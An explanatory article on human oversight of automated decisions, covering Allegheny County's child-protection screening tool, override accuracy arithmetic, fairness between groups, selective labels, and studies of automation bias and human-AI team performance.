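# Human oversight of automated decisions: accuracy, discretion and equal access

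## What does it mean to keep a person in an automated decision?

Human oversight of an automated decision means that a person has the power to check, change or replace an algorithm's proposed decision about someone. Courts use algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and child protection agencies use them to estimate which children are in danger. Employers use them to rank applicants, lenders to estimate the chance of default, and universities to sort applications. An algorithm's *recommendation* is its output, which may be a score, a ranking or a proposed decision. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the recommendation.

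An override can make a decision more or less accurate. It can also bring in something the score leaves out, such as mercy, and can make access to liberty, jobs or credit more or less equal between groups. An override that helps in one of these respects may not help in the others.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, finds that most risk instruments now in use appear to rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, which some US courts consult before trial, adds up weights for nine factors. Findings about people who correct a tool this simple may not apply to people who work with the language models of 2026, which can read a whole case file.

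### From a phone call to a hearing

The child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, is a well-documented example. It has used a scoring tool since August 2016, according to the county's public page on the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A teacher might call the hotline, for example, because a boy comes to school hungry. For most of these reports, the law lets the county choose whether to open an investigation, which staff call screening in, or dismiss the report, which they call screening out.

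Next, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a call screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds other members of the household. The screener's entries already shape the result, because the tool draws on records about the people entered. The screener then runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. Its developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 earlier reports and 800 items of administrative data, such as previous reports about the family.

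The score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The county's public page describes it more loosely, as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm. These differ because some harmed children stay at home, and children are removed only when officials act, so the score partly predicts what officials will do. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. The county dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Choices like these are also a form of human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that people select the training data and frame the question a system answers long before anyone reads a particular score.

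If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number, and the software preselects investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and no child is under seven, the notice reads "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects dismissal. In all other cases the screener sees the number and nothing is preselected. An intake supervisor can change either preset, and the county reports that supervisors regularly do. A high-risk flag makes investigation the default but does not require it, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

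If the report goes forward, it passes to an investigator who never sees the score. The investigator can therefore form a fresh view of the family, although the score has helped determine which families face an investigation.

Pennsylvania law governs the later stages. The county has 60 days from the report to assess the family and decide whether to accept it for services. A parent who objects can appeal within 45 days of the notice's mailing date, first to the county agency, on the ground that the child is not at risk. If the agency rejects the appeal, the parent can request a hearing before the state department, where the county has the burden of proof. County workers need a judge's authorisation to take custody of a child.

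### Four positions a person can hold

The screener, the supervisor, the county's managers and the hearing officer all take part in the process, but their powers differ. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort such roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. They call the role a gate if no decision can take effect without the person, and a switch if the process runs by itself but the person can stop or divert it. A manager who must approve each rejection is a gate, but the same manager looking at the same list is a switch if rejections go out on Friday unless the manager objects.

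| Position | Cases the person sees | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decides with a score in hand | Every case that reaches the desk | There is no decision |
| Approves or stops a proposed decision | Every proposal, often with a preset answer | With mandatory approval, there is no decision; with a veto only, the proposal takes effect |
| Monitors many decisions | Totals, samples or alerts | Decisions continue as before |
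| Hears appeals | Only cases that someone contests | The earlier decision usually stands |

A hotline screener who sees a score but no preset answer makes the decision themselves, as does a judge who reads a risk score before sentencing. The supervisor who finds "investigate" preselected is approving or stopping a proposal, and the preselection makes agreeing easier. In Allegheny, monitoring includes revising the protocols, which the county has done over the years in response to staff comments and its own data. These revisions affect only later decisions, whereas an operator who watches a process as it runs can step in before an outcome takes effect.

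An appeal can bring out evidence that nobody had at the start, but only if somebody asks for one. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) objects that a right to later human review puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to request a review.

A person can hold one of these positions without using it. A manager who clicks "approve" on every file is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense but checks nothing, which is why some laws require "meaningful" human involvement. Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. Allegheny's investigators can, because they work without the score. A hospital doctor who has used an early-warning system for years may have come to think about danger in its categories, which would make the doctor a weaker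 check on it.

### Cases that never reach anyone

Many decision processes have several stages, and the person often acts at the last one. Crootof and her co-authors imagine a company whose software scans each résumé for certain terms and each video interview for signs of certain traits, then rejects everyone who falls short. If nobody reviews the process or its results, no person has assessed the rejected applicants.

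More often, only some of the people in a process get human consideration. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected because of a low automated score, even if a manager clicks to finalise the rejection. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired, even though it rejected some candidates without a person considering them.

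Early filtering also lets managers override the algorithm in only one direction. A manager who sees only the top fifty applicants can reject someone the algorithm ranked highly, but cannot choose someone it ranked 300th. The filter is hard to check as well, because the employer does not learn how the excluded applicants would have done in the job.

Responsibility for such a filter is disputed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case before a federal court in California, job applicants make the as yet unproved claim that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, sex, age and disability. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* places the case within a wider practice of using software to remove candidates before anyone reads their applications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings of November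 2026 in which the company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the contested decisions, and says that each customer switches on and configures the tools.

When a child protection hotline dismisses a report, the family escapes an investigation, which it may well prefer, but the child loses the chance of protection if the danger was real. Pennsylvania's appeal procedure for these cases covers decisions to accept a family for services, so it doesn't cover dismissed reports. In Allegheny County, a supervisor can at least reverse a preselected dismissal before it takes effect. A county that let its software close low-scoring reports automatically would remove the only person who could prevent a mistaken dismissal.

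### Three arrangements to compare

Whether a person improves or worsens decisions depends on which of three arrangements are being compared. In the first, *human alone*, a person decides without the algorithm, as Allegheny's screeners did before 2016, when they looked through whatever records they had time for. Under *algorithm alone*, the recommendation takes effect without anyone's review. For example, the county might investigate every report that scores at or above a threshold chosen by people, such as 15, and no others. In an *assisted decision*, a person decides after seeing the recommendation, as the county's screeners do now.

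Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare an algorithm's prediction with a judge's. Let *Y* be the outcome being predicted, such as a new arrest, and let *X* be the recorded facts, such as age and past convictions. The algorithm's prediction is a function of those facts alone, *f*(*X*). The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is facts about the case that the judge can see but that are missing from the algorithm's data, and *ε* is noise, such as fatigue or a striking but irrelevant detail. *Accuracy* is how often decisions match *Y*.

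The facts in *U* are the person's *private information*. On a hotline they might include a caller's evident grudge against the family, or a grandmother who has just moved in. These facts are the best reason to expect that a person could improve on a good algorithm, and noise, *ε*, is the best reason to expect the opposite. But the two can feel alike to the person deciding. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list a defendant's expressions of remorse under *U* and a defendant's demeanour under noise, and a judge may struggle to separate them. Which facts belong in *U* also depends on the tool. A statistical score built from administrative records doesn't use what the caller said, whereas a language model could read a transcript of the call.

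An algorithm that predicts better than judges may still fail to improve their decisions when offered as advice, because they may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. Judges also have aims besides prediction, such as deterrence and retribution, so they may depart from a forecast even when they believe it.

### Why have a person there at all?

There are two broad accounts of what the person is for. In the first, the person's value lies in catching errors and so making the decision more correct. Crootof and her co-authors distinguish several kinds of error. The algorithm may have a fact wrong. It may be right about people in general but wrong about a particular patient, as when a tool that rates the risk of an operation assumes that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Or it may reproduce a bias in its data.

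On the other account, the person is there to keep room for judgement and custom. *Discretion* is the authority to decide a case by one's own judgement instead of by a fixed rule or score. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, writes that judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals must treat everyone alike by following rules but also respond to the particular case, and that no objective formula sets the balance. Officials often balance the two by using an *informal norm*, an unwritten standard they share, such as leniency towards the young. A hotline office might have a norm that a first report about an exhausted new mother calls for an offer of help before an investigation.

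Crootof and her co-authors list nine roles that a person might fill, several of which have little to do with accuracy. A person can give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, be accountable for the result, or slow the process down. Crootof and her co-authors add that policymakers may want these things even if they reduce performance somewhat.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. If people are there to catch errors, they should override the algorithm mostly when they have information it lacks or the record is wrong, and assisted decisions should match outcomes better than the algorithm alone. A better algorithm, or one with access to more of the case, should leave people with less to do. If people are there for judgement and custom, they should override the algorithm because of considerations the score omits, even when they accept the forecast. For example,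 a judge may release a nineteen-year-old despite believing that the risk is high. That release may look like a mistake when measured against the forecast outcome, but on the second account it may be what the judge is there to do. Officials presumably both catch errors and apply judgement and custom, sometimes in the same case.

Neither account guarantees fair treatment between groups. A *disparity* is a difference between groups in the rate of a given decision, either raw or among people who are alike in relevant respects. Suppose a county investigates 40 of every 100 reports about one group and 30 of every 100 about another. The raw disparity is ten percentage points. If the county treats reports with the same score identically, the disparity at equal scores is zero. *Equal access* is a stricter standard, under which people with equal claims should have the same chance of an opportunity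 or service, whatever their group. If the score overstates the danger in one group, treating equal scores identically still denies its members an equal chance of being left alone.

A screener who notices the overstatement and corrects for it brings the county closer to equal access, but one who looks for mistakes only in the files of families that seem respectable moves it further away, even if every correction is right. A custom such as leniency towards the young can also have either effect. It can spare teenagers of every background a night in jail, or mainly those who remind the judge of his own children.

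## How can anyone tell whether an override was right, or fair?

Two screeners on a child protection hotline can override the same share of an algorithm's recommendations, even if one mostly corrects its mistakes and the other mostly adds new ones. Their records would look alike at the time. To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs a definition of a right decision and some knowledge of what happened afterwards.

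### When do overrides improve accuracy?

The arithmetic is simple for a decision with only two possible answers, such as whether to release a defendant. Overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right answer, and overriding a right one produces the wrong answer. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that people override, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. Right overrides add *rq* to accuracy and wrong ones subtract *r*(1 − *q*), so accuracy changes by

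*rq* − *r*(1 − *q*) = *r*(2*q* − 1).

Overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right. If people override 10% of recommendations and 70% of those overrides are right, accuracy rises by four percentage points, but if only 30% are right, it falls by four.

Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct a mistake, and random overrides of a good algorithm fall well short of that. If an algorithm is 80% accurate, only 20% of random overrides will correct a mistake, so overriding 10% of its recommendations at random would lower accuracy by six percentage points. To break even, a person has to pick cases in which the algorithm errs at two and a half times its usual rate. For an algorithm that is 95% accurate, the figure is ten times. A reviewer who improves on a crude score may therefore do harm when working with a much stronger model on the same task. Because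 nobody can correct more mistakes than the algorithm makes, anyone who overrides more than 40% of an 80% accurate algorithm's recommendations will lower accuracy, however skilled they are.

The override rate alone reveals little about whether the overrides were right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which the algorithm is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Final accuracy is 100% if they override exactly its mistakes, but 33.3% if they override only correct recommendations.

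*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for the formula. The researchers asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable and gave them advice from the language model GPT-5.1. They chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about 32% of those overrides were right. Random overrides would have been right 25% of the time, so participants did somewhat better than chance. But their success rate was still far below one half, so final accuracy was about 64%, eleven points lower than the advice alone. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before, but the study excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have done better.

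Accuracy can also rise without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. Participants who saw only the model's overall advice made the right decision 61.8% of the time, while those who also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, were right 66.9% of the time. But the second group mainly followed the advice more often, accepting more of the correct advice and catching only 35.4% of the model's mistakes, against 43.8% in the first group. Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, make the general point that if overrides are unrelated to whether the recommendation is correct, following it more often raises expected accuracy. An agency that retrains its reviewers and sees accuracy improve should therefore also check how many of the algorithm's mistakes they catch, because they may simply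 be overriding it less often.

### When one mistake is worse than another

So far, holding a harmless person has counted the same as releasing someone who goes on to offend, but few courts would weigh the two errors equally. Suppose a missed danger does 1 unit of harm and a needless restriction does *c* units. A lenient override, such as releasing a defendant whom the algorithm would hold, prevents *c* units of harm when it is right and causes 1 when it is wrong. On average, it does more good than harm if it is right more than 1/(1 + *c*) of the time. A harsh override must be right more than *c*/(1 + *c*) of the time.

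Suppose a county regards a missed danger to a child as four times as bad as a needless investigation, so that *c* is 0.25. Staff who dismiss reports that the tool flagged then need to be right more than 80% of the time, while staff who investigate reports it rated as safe need to be right only 20% of the time. A single accuracy figure for all overrides would hide this difference.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies weights like these to a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether an arrested person must post cash bail or can be released on a signature, and in some cases sees a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score. In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the judge alone did better than the score alone if a needless demand for cash bail counted at least 1.78 times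 as heavily as a release followed by a new offence. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive. The right weight depends on how much a community values liberty and safety, so no statistical method can supply it.

### What overrides do to the gap between groups

The effect of overrides on access is calculated differently, using each group's final approval rate. This is the algorithm's approval rate for the group, plus the share of the group whose rejections were overturned, minus the share whose approvals were overturned. An invented example has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups.

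| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm approves | 600 | 400 |
| Reviewers change refusal to approval | 80 | 40 |
| Reviewers change approval to refusal | 20 | 60 |
| Final approvals | 660 | 380 |

The gap in approval rates grows from 20 to 28 percentage points. Reviewers overrode 100 recommendations in each group, so an auditor who compared only override rates would find no problem.

The table contains no information about accuracy. Reviewers overrode 200 of 2,000 recommendations, so *r* is 10%. Accuracy falls by two percentage points if 40% of the overrides were right and rises by two if 60% were, but the gap is 28 points in both cases. An employer or lender therefore can't use evidence that its reviewers improve accuracy to show anything about access, and reviewers who narrow a gap may also be making decisions less accurate.

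A wider gap does not prove unfairness either, since the algorithm might have wrongly refused more people in group A. Equal access concerns people with equal claims, so a fair test has to compare those people across groups. In the version where 60% of overrides are right, suppose the algorithm wrongly refused 100 qualified people in each group. Reviewers might overturn 60 of those refusals in group A and 20 in group B. Overall accuracy still rises by two points, but a qualified person whom the algorithm refused is three times as likely to have the refusal overturned in group A as in group B.

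Overrides meant to correct bias do not always improve decisions. In an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), people suspected bias and overrode recommendations more often when the accompanying explanation highlighted gender. According to the McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, the difference was 4.5 percentage points, and the extra overrides were no more accurate than others.

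### Can hiding group membership make things worse?

People often try to prevent bias by keeping race or gender out of the algorithm. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that this can backfire when a person with mistaken beliefs makes the final decision.

In their model, an official estimates something about an applicant, such as a future test score, starting from a belief about how each group performs. The official then sees a prediction, which is the average result of past applicants with the same recorded characteristics. A group-blind prediction averages the two groups together, while a group-specific prediction averages each separately. To be accurate, the official combines the prediction with the earlier belief, giving more weight to whichever seems more reliable.

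Suppose group A averages 51 points and group B 49, but the official believes the averages are 55 and 45. A group-blind prediction of 50 matches the official's overall average, so the official has no reason to revise their belief in a ten-point gap. If the official instead sees group-specific predictions of 51 and 49 and gives them three-quarters of the weight, the estimates become 52 and 48, and the gap shrinks to four points.

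The ranking reverses when no person is involved. Applying the group-blind prediction directly produces no gap, while applying the group-specific one produces a gap of two points. Someone who tested only the algorithm would choose the group-blind version as more equal and end up with the larger gap in actual decisions.

For the simple case with equal numbers of past applicants from each group, the expected gap after a group-specific prediction is

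(*σ*²*δ* + ½*nτ*²*Δ*) / (*σ*² + ½*nτ*²),

where *δ* is the gap the official believes in, *Δ* is the true gap, *n* is the number of past applicants, *σ*² is the variance of individual results and *τ*² measures the official's uncertainty about each group's average. More data, or a less certain official, moves the result towards the true gap. After a group-blind prediction the gap stays at *δ*, however much data there is.

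The result holds only if the official overestimates the gap and is willing to learn from data. The model does not cover officials who dislike a group rather than misjudge it, or training data that understate one group's performance. The proof covers numerical estimates, although Gillis and colleagues expect similar results for yes-or-no decisions that use a threshold. They leave aside the legal and ethical objections to using protected characteristics.

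The researchers tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how people had done on a short mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of other test-takers. The researchers randomly showed some participants averages for men and women together and others separate averages. Women had done better overall. Guesses made with the combined averages favored men, after the researchers weighted the profiles to match the real mix of test-takers. Guesses made with separate averages did not differ detectably between men and women.

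This result supports the model less than it appears to, because participants were not simply underrating women. Participants who saw combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. Seeing separate averages raised their guesses for women, which made those guesses more accurate but widened the gap between the sexes. The original result seems to have arisen because participants misunderstood how education relates to test scores among women, who were less likely than men to have a degree. Gillis and colleagues labelled the experiment preliminary and incomplete in their 2023 version. In a talk abstract on the same work, Gillis (2025) says it confirms that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences for fairness. That is a fair reading, but it is a weaker claim than saying that including them reduces disparities.

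Testing the algorithm alone cannot establish whether an assisted decision is fair. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a Canadian policy paper, criticizes public debate for still often assuming otherwise.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Applying the accuracy rule requires counting the right overrides, which is often impossible. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if it releases the defendant, and a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses this *selective labels* problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child protection,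 where placement in foster care appears in the data only for reports that staff chose to investigate.

A court finds out whether a judge was wrong to release a defendant whom the algorithm would have held, but never whether a judge was wrong to hold a defendant whom the algorithm would have released. An organisation that learns only from its own records will likewise notice its mistaken approvals but miss its mistaken refusals, which may well push its staff towards refusal.

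*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that comparing approval rates between groups doesn't require data on outcomes, so an agency can do it from its decision log. It is harder to tell whether equally qualified people were treated equally, because that requires the same missing data as measuring accuracy.

Researchers can't safely assume that people who were held would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts, because the judge may have used private information, meaning facts that aren't in the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases 70 who have a relative in court ready to vouch for them, and seven of these miss their hearing. The judge holds the other 30, of whom 12 would have missed it. A researcher who applies the released group's 10% rate to everyone will conclude that releasing all 100 would lead to ten missed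 hearings, when the true number is 19, so the judge's caution will look like a mistake. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats private information as a further difficulty on top of the missing outcomes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues add that standard statistical corrections often fail even when no such hidden facts exist. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, for instance, there are no outcomes for similar people from which to estimate what would have happened. They suggest learning from cases in which experts consistently agree, though experts who agree may share a prejudice.

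The way cases reach the decision-maker can provide better answers. In Dane County, each case had an even, random chance of being decided with or without the judge seeing the recommendation. About the same share of people in both groups would therefore stay out of trouble if released. That share is unknown, but it cancels out when the groups are compared. Suppose that, per 100 cases, the judge releases 57 people who stay out of trouble without seeing the recommendation and 60 after seeing it. The recommendation has then spared three harmless people per 100 from cash bail, although the number of harmless people who still had to pay is unknown. Researchers can count offences by released people directly. Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

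A trial of this kind measures the average effect of showing judges a recommendation, so it cannot establish whether a particular override was right or wrong. It also gives only a range for how well the algorithm would perform alone, since a judge decided every case in Dane County. Its estimates hold only if seeing the recommendation in one case does not change how the judge handles the next, which is less plausible if judges learn from the tool.

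Researchers can also use the near-random assignment of cases to decision-makers who differ in severity, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe in an earlier version of their paper. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and six of those miss court, while a lenient judge with a similar mix of cases releases 80 and 14 miss court. The 20 additional people account for eight missed hearings, a rate of 40%, which is evidence of how some of the defendants the strict judge holds would behave if released. Researchers can use the same variation to compare judges with an algorithm at equal release rates. The inference is weaker if the judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as how much danger to accept, because the lenient judge may then hold some people whom the strict one would release.

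Finally, some outcomes are recorded outside the system that made the decision. For example, a hospital that treats an injured child keeps a record whether or not the county investigated the family. Gillis and colleagues cite work by Grimon and Mills, who used child hospitalisations to study social workers' decisions. Such records can show what happened after a report was dismissed, but not what would have happened had staff decided differently. If an investigated child stays out of hospital, the investigation may have prevented harm or may have been unnecessary.

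### When a recorded error serves another aim

Even with complete records, overrides could be judged only against the outcome that somebody chose to record. *Ground(less) Truth* distinguishes the outcome that decision-makers care about from the proxy recorded in its place. Courts, for example, care about new offences but can usually observe only new arrests. A release can look like a mistake if the police later arrest the person for an offence they did not commit.

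Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of the Dane County method, which evaluates each decision by what the person would do if released on a signature. Imposing cash bail on someone who would commit an offence with or without it therefore counts as a correct decision, even though the bail did not prevent the offence.

Sometimes the official has an aim that the recorded outcome does not reflect, like the judge who releases a nineteen-year-old despite believing the risk is high. The cost weights help to show when such a decision is reasonable. Suppose a defendant is the only carer of two small children, and a court considers detaining this parent needlessly three times as bad as a missed hearing. With *c* at 3, release is justified if the parent's chance of appearing is above 25%. A judge who puts that chance at 40% should release the parent, even though the release will probably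 be recorded as a mistake. A researcher who gives every defendant the same weight will misjudge this decision.

However, officials could excuse almost any error in this way after the fact. It helps if an agency states its aims in advance and has staff record a reason for each override, so that others can check whether the pattern of overrides fits the stated aims and reasons. For example, if staff are being lenient towards sole carers, the leniency should appear in sole carers' cases, at similar rates whatever their race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes a sentencing study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from algorithmic advice. A court might openly defend leniency towards the young, and perhaps towards people who would lose a job, but it could not defend the pattern by race on the same grounds.

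When an override serves a genuine aim other than accuracy, some accuracy is given up to achieve it. If a court releases 50 sole carers against the algorithm's recommendation and 20 of them miss a hearing, people can reasonably disagree about whether keeping the families together justified the missed hearings.

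## Does adding a person usually make automated decisions more accurate?

Psychologists compared human forecasts with formulas long before courts or employers used algorithms. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The clinicians weighed the facts in their heads, while the rules combined recorded facts by a fixed formula. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

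Later reviews with far more data had similar results. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, although in many others the two were about equal.

Most of this work compares the human alone with the algorithm alone, so it leaves open what happens when a clinician sees the formula's answer and can change it. Meehl accepted that clinicians should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows the professor has just broken a leg. A broken leg is an ideal reason to overrule the formula, because the clinician can easily recognise it and it makes the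 outing almost impossible. Many of the facts that tempt people to override an algorithm, such as a defendant's manner in court, are much weaker evidence.

### When does the combination beat both partners?

The broadest evidence on assisted decisions comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review in *Nature Human Behaviour* that MIT Sloan (2024) describes as the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question. The review pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together.

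On average, the human and the automated system together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), conventionally a small effect. But together they did 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone. The second result is somewhat encouraging for a court that must by law leave the decision to a judge. An employer that is free to automate would probably do better to use only the stronger of the two, at least if accuracy is all that matters. But the employer would have to know which was stronger, and the researchers knew that only because they had tested both.

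The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People's changes to the AI's answers therefore added a net four errors per 100 hotel reviews and removed a net 17 per 100 birds.

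Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who know a task better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. This fits the fact that overriding an algorithm improves accuracy only when the algorithm is wrong.

When people chose between set options, as in most decisions about bail or credit, the human-AI combination performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed 0.19 standard deviations better, although with only 34 such results the gain could be due to chance. Giving people explanations or the AI's confidence level made no reliable difference. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor for any particular office.

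The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all of them tested systems far weaker than those of 2026. The finding about relative ability probably applies to newer systems better than the overall average does. If so, adding a person will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

People can still contribute useful knowledge despite these losses. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has often produced better results than either alone. A formula can average the two so that their separate errors partly cancel. A person who sees the recommendation has to decide case by case how much weight to give it, and may do this badly.

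### Why do people override the wrong recommendations?

An experiment with risk scores showed several of these mistakes at once. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 1,156 people online to forecast whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 to forecast whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases, estimating the probability from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

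Each forecast scored 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast risk of the bad event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 30% forecast for a borrower who then repaid would score 0.91. The table gives average scores for four of the arrangements and for the algorithm alone.

| What participants had | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Case description only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
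| Description and risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own forecast first, then the risk score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Risk score, then the real outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Simply showing people the risk score closed 46% of the gap between human and algorithm in the pretrial cases and 68% in the loans. No arrangement closed the gap completely. The participants were not judges or loan officers, who may use a score differently.

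The main problem was that people could not tell which recommendations were wrong. Green and Chen presented the score in five ways in each of two settings, which gave ten groups. Only one group relied more on the score when it was more accurate. Three groups relied on it less, and the other six showed no detectable relationship between reliance and accuracy. People's confidence did not indicate how accurate they were either.

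Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) found a similar problem with monitoring. They gave 292 online participants a prediction task and let them choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and they were seven percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its recommendations. But participants who could make adjustments were least likely to do so when the recommendations were least accurate. Human oversight therefore made people more willing to use the algorithm but made its decisions less accurate. The same could happen at an agency that adds a reviewer to win public trust.

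One reason people let bad advice through is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. In an earlier study that *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites, experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. They would have misread some of those cases without any advice, so automation bias doesn't explain the whole figure. A second study cited there, of physicians reading heart tracings, did measure their unaided accuracy. Compared with that baseline, they were more accurate when the advice was correct and far less accurate when it was wrong.

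Skill does not reliably prevent automated tools from making people less accurate. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool.

People can also stop following advice that is usually good. Several earlier experiments cited by Green and Chen found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than another person's. In Green and Chen's own pretrial experiment, some participants learned the outcome after each case. On the first case, 42.9% of them gave exactly the algorithm's forecast. After seeing one outcome, they did so 26.4% of the time on average, and their final accuracy was no better than that of people who weren't shown the forecast.

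Distrust may explain part of that fall, but Green and Chen point out that participants also began to forecast 0% or 100%, mistakenly copying the all-or-nothing outcomes. A defendant either returns to court or does not, so a sensible forecast of 30% looks wrong either way. Officials who hear mainly about individual failures could make the same mistake.

People also make poor overrides when they give too much weight to a vivid fact. Grove's review found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when they had interviewed the person, perhaps because an interview leaves strong impressions of little predictive value. A single conspicuous number can also sway judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience followed the false prices as closely as students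 did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

In Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, participants could see defendants' race, which the algorithm did not use. When they were shown the score in its ordinary form, the direction in which their forecasts deviated from it differed by race, and the gap in average deviation was 2.3 percentage points, to the disadvantage of Black defendants. When the algorithm's forecast was higher than people's usual unaided guess, participants gave it half the weight in forecasts about Black defendants but only 12% in forecasts about white defendants. So even a score that treats two defendants identically can raise one's assessed risk more than the other's once a person interprets it. The experiment does not show whether real judges behave this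 way, a question that the court studies address.

Forming a view before seeing the score reduced these racial differences. The gap in average deviation fell to 0.6 points, and accuracy rose. Part of the benefit came from practice, because participants' first forecasts improved as they saw more of the algorithm's answers. They could learn from the algorithm in this study because it remained more accurate than they were.

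### Would doctors notice a failing system?

In a medical trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested what happens when a system gets worse. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then altered its recommendations so that it was right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third ten and never in the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the accompanying picture also came from different recordings, as a further sign of a malfunction.

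The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. At the start, they did worse than if they had accepted every recommendation. Later they did better than the failing AI by catching some of its mistakes, but worse than physicians did before seeing its advice. Each sound had only two possible labels and the AI was always wrong in the last set, so 58% accuracy means the physicians still accepted 42% of its recommendations. That is within the range of acceptance rates for wrong mammogram advice two decades earlier.

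Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

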